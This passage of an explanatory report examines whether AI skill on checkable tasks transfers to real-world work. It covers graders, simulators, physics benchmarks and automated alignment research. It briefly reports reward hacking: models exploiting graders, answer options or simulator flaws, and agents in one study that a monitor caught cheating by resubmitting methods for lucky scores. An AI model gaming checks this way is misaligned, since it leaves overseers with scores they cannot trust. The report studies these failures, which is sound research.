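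Reed also doubts that a developer could make the missing data inside a data centre. An isolated system would have to measure its progress with its own tests, and its scores could keep rising without it getting better at the real task. As evidence, he cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he adds that whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose, and that a simulator can't use this information because it doesn't exist until they choose.

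Reed admits that the argument is partly a guess. Its best support is how developers now work. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Developers would have less need for such piecemeal work if skills spread easily from one task to another. Reed also says that Claude writes good advice about the card game Dominion but plays it poorly. This example is weaker because Dominion has exact rules, so a developer could fix the problem with self-play and compute alone. Negotiating with people is a better example, because copies of a model may not behave as people do.

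#### The optimists' reply

Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that a better learning algorithm could remove most of the need for real-world data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed far more practice. Once AI has automated its own research, it might find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. If that algorithm quickly mastered law, video games and predictions about drugs, it would probably learn physical tasks quickly too, and testing it on a small sample of real tasks could confirm this.

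The teenager has also spent 16 years seeing and moving around before the first lesson, so the 20 hours understate how much data people need. The comparison still shows that a much better learner is possible. Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without varied real problems to try them on. But a developer could make some of these comparisons with data it already had, by keeping whole fields out of training and measuring how fast each algorithm learned them. That would work for fields with good records, which Reed says are few.

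Davidson expects money to help too. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments, says the supply of experts limits how fast this can grow. For example, environments that train models to resist malicious instructions need people who are very good at attacking models, and few people are. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail.

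The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Davidson says AI could transform the world within months of automating its own research, whereas the sceptics expect the necessary advances to take perhaps five years, 20 years or longer.

### Hilton's lag

In his 2025 forecast, Hilton thought it plausible that AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics for two to five years or more before it automated much of the economy. He expected AI to keep improving in hard-to-check fields, partly through pretraining and partly through transfer from checkable tasks. Where that was too slow, he expected companies to eventually find it worth paying for feedback from long, expensive real-world tasks. He thought building the means to collect that feedback could take several years, whereas nearly everything needed for superhuman mathematics already existed.

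A rough calculation from revenue gave a similar result. AI companies earned tens of billions of dollars a year, or about 0.01% of world output. OpenAI's projections implied tenfold growth in four years. If revenue then grew tenfold again over the next four, it would still be only about 1% of world output by 2033. AI creates more value than its developers collect, but Hilton considered this revenue forecast very optimistic by ordinary standards.

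AI has since advanced very quickly in mathematics, which could make the lag longer, because a breakthrough in theorem proving doesn't speed up the collection of business or medical data. But the lag may not have begun yet. OpenAI's October model had no result to report for about nine in ten of the open problems it tried, so it may still fall short of Hilton's standard for superhuman mathematics.

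Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt replied that Hilton's conclusion might depend heavily on this exclusion. An AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check could do a lot of research programming, and automating all research engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast. But faster research would shorten only the research part of the lag. If half of a four-year lag were spent waiting for real-world results, tripling the speed of the other half would reduce the total to two years and eight months. Greenblatt still agreed that Hilton's scenario was plausible.

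### Transfer from tasks that programs can check

The lag would be shorter if practice on mathematics and code also improved other skills. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of a modest kind of transfer. They wrote practice problems on the same scientific topics in three answer formats (formulas and similar expressions, numbers, and multiple choice). They then trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model, each on a single format.

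| Format of training answers | Formula problems | Multiple-choice mathematics and engineering | AIME 2024 (numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Formulas | 29.7% | 45.5% | 22.7% |
| Numbers | 27.3% | 46.1% | 27.0% |
| Multiple choice | 25.0% | 34.7% | 17.7% |

All three kinds of training helped on all three tests. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but training on them helped least, even on other multiple-choice questions. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to work backwards from the options. If so, a format that is easy to check can also let a model skip the reasoning that would transfer to other questions.

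Another experiment tested whether training in one subject improves performance in another. After a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 3,000 mathematics problems, its average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. Its score on physics problems rose from 15.6% to 18.8%, a smaller gain that still appears real. In 2025, Absolute Zero had similarly improved a model's performance in mathematics by training it only on code.

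In all these tests, a program or a model could check the answers against a key. The results show transfer between checkable tasks, which is much easier than transfer to choosing a research project or managing a company. Hilton's impression was that most progress in software had come on easy-to-check tasks, with some transfer to the rest. A more direct test would give one of two identical models extra training in mathematics, then have experts compare the two models' work on open-ended tasks without knowing which model had produced it.

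### Models as graders

When no program can check an answer, a developer can ask a language model to grade it. Even formulas can require this, because the same formula can take many forms. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a model on their formula problems with three different graders, and the choice of grader decided whether the training worked:

| Grader | Agreement with people on difficult cases | Average score after training (13.3% before) |
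|---|---|---|
| Program that applies fixed rules | 6% | 16.3% |
| Small model trained to compare answers | 83% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 95% | 31.8% |

The difficult cases were those where the fixed rules and a strong model disagreed, so they make the program look worse than it usually is. The small model's result is more worrying, because training with it left the student worse than before even though it agreed with people on five out of six cases.

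A good grader can sometimes replace an answer key. In the experiment with 3,000 mathematics problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its 43.4% without reference answers. Its grader was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller model's solutions. Training with answer keys and a rule-based checker, on problems chosen to suit that checker, produced only 39.6%.

But this success depended on a grader much stronger than the student. When the small model graded itself, its score rose only from 35.2% to 38.8%, and training it to grade didn't help further. The large grader also had to be trained on the student's own mistakes. When it was trained on other models' solutions, the student did slightly worse than with an untrained grader of the same size. A grader may therefore need retraining as the student changes, with labels from a model reliable enough to supply them.

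A leading developer has no stronger model to use as a grader. DeepSeekMath-V2 addressed this by using more compute to confirm flaws in proofs, but a business plan can have flaws that nobody can confirm until the business has failed.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried ordinary conversation and writing, which have no single correct answer. Their small model compared pairs of its own responses and trained on the results. Its win rate in creative writing rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, but another model, GPT-4.1, judged the final test. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more extreme result. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with model judges beat several leading models on difficult prompts and creative writing. Only human readers could determine whether such a small model had become a remarkable writer or had learned to produce text that model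 judges rate highly.

### Simulators

When people know the equations that govern a system, computation can replace many measurements. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents for the width of the disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The expected method was to solve the Navier–Stokes equations numerically, which requires no wind tunnel.

Better mathematics could allow more problems to be simulated. A commenter on Hilton's essay imagined industries that build and test prototypes only because the mathematics is too slow. If a prototype now takes six months and $50,000, a system that solved the equations might test dozens of designs a day. The commenter didn't know which industries fit this description, but thought there was a decent chance that some did.

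An inaccurate simulator can still be useful for choosing what to test. Suppose that the true quality of N designs has a standard deviation of σ, and that the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of τ. If both follow normal distributions, the design that looks best is better than the average by about

σ² / √(σ² + τ²) × √(2 ln N).

If the errors are as large as the real differences (τ = σ), choosing the best simulated design still gives 71% of the advantage that a perfect simulator would give. But the winning design will look twice as good as it is, so someone has to test it before relying on it. A developer could simulate 1,000 designs, build the best ten and use the results to correct the simulator. This would need new data, but much less than building all 1,000.

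The errors are rarely independent in practice. A system that trains for a long time in a simulator will find designs that exploit the simulator's mistakes, as it would with any other flawed check. Transformer describes a further objection from sceptics, that models can't simulate messy real-world settings well until they have data from those settings. This is a serious problem for markets and negotiations, but much less so for fluids, whose equations people already know.

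### Well-defined calculations in physics

The fluid problem was one of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that Chandra and colleagues collected from specialists. An expert in the right area could typically solve one in a day or less. Every answer was a hard-to-guess number or list of numbers, so a program could check it.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with web access, at about $2.30 each on average, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each model had only one run, so differences of a few problems mean little. Several of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first, but on closer examination the errors were in the experts' solutions. Some contributors had used AI tools when solving their problems, so the answers might have leaked, though Chandra and colleagues knew of no public copies.

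These problems begin late in research. Physicists first need a theory, then an interesting question about it, then a calculation that might answer the question. Chandra and colleagues deliberately left out important open problems, and their questions mostly extended known results with known techniques. In their experience, agents dwell on uninteresting details when asked to propose problems, and are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They couldn't measure either weakness and acknowledged that other physicists might have had different experiences.

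In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per run. A laboratory experiment can easily cost thousands of times as much, so running an agent for longer is not the main expense.

### Automated research with quick measurements

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, includes measurable problems and problems that depend on judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten measurable ones, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received scores on several benchmarks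 and shared the result with the others.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and most of the improvement carried over to larger models. Using several benchmarks was important because methods tuned on only one did not generalise.

After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents had also beaten the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers had worked on. The comparison favours the agents because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas made no difference. With so many quick trials, the agents could find good directions without guidance.

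A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. None of the final methods came from cheating.

Chen and colleagues warn that other failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. If 150 trials on one problem took three days each instead of 30 minutes, five agents would need 90 days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than abilities that are quicker to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast the results of experiments, and looking for quick measurements that predict slow ones.

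### Choosing which research to do

Choosing the right experiments matters more when experiments are slow. If 5% of ideas work, 150 trials will include about seven good ones, but four experiments a year have only a 19% chance of including at least one. If better judgment meant that 25% of the ideas tried were good, that chance would rise to 68%.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time. For the final 92 pairs of proposals, which included only confident judgments and scores at least two points apart, estimated agreement was 77%.

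The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The test used so few pairs that the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were also among the best models at general agent tasks, scored near chance. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested were within two standard deviations of chance. The test is too small to rank the models, but it gives no sign that progress on checkable tasks has improved this kind of judgment.

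Part of the failure may come from how models read the proposals. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 were among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

The researchers' choices are also an uncertain standard. If two people each pick the better proposal 87% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree about 77% of the time. Under those assumptions, even a model with perfect judgment would match a single researcher only 87% of the time. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion. The results of the research would be a better standard, but getting them would require carrying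 out both proposals in each pair, which could take months.
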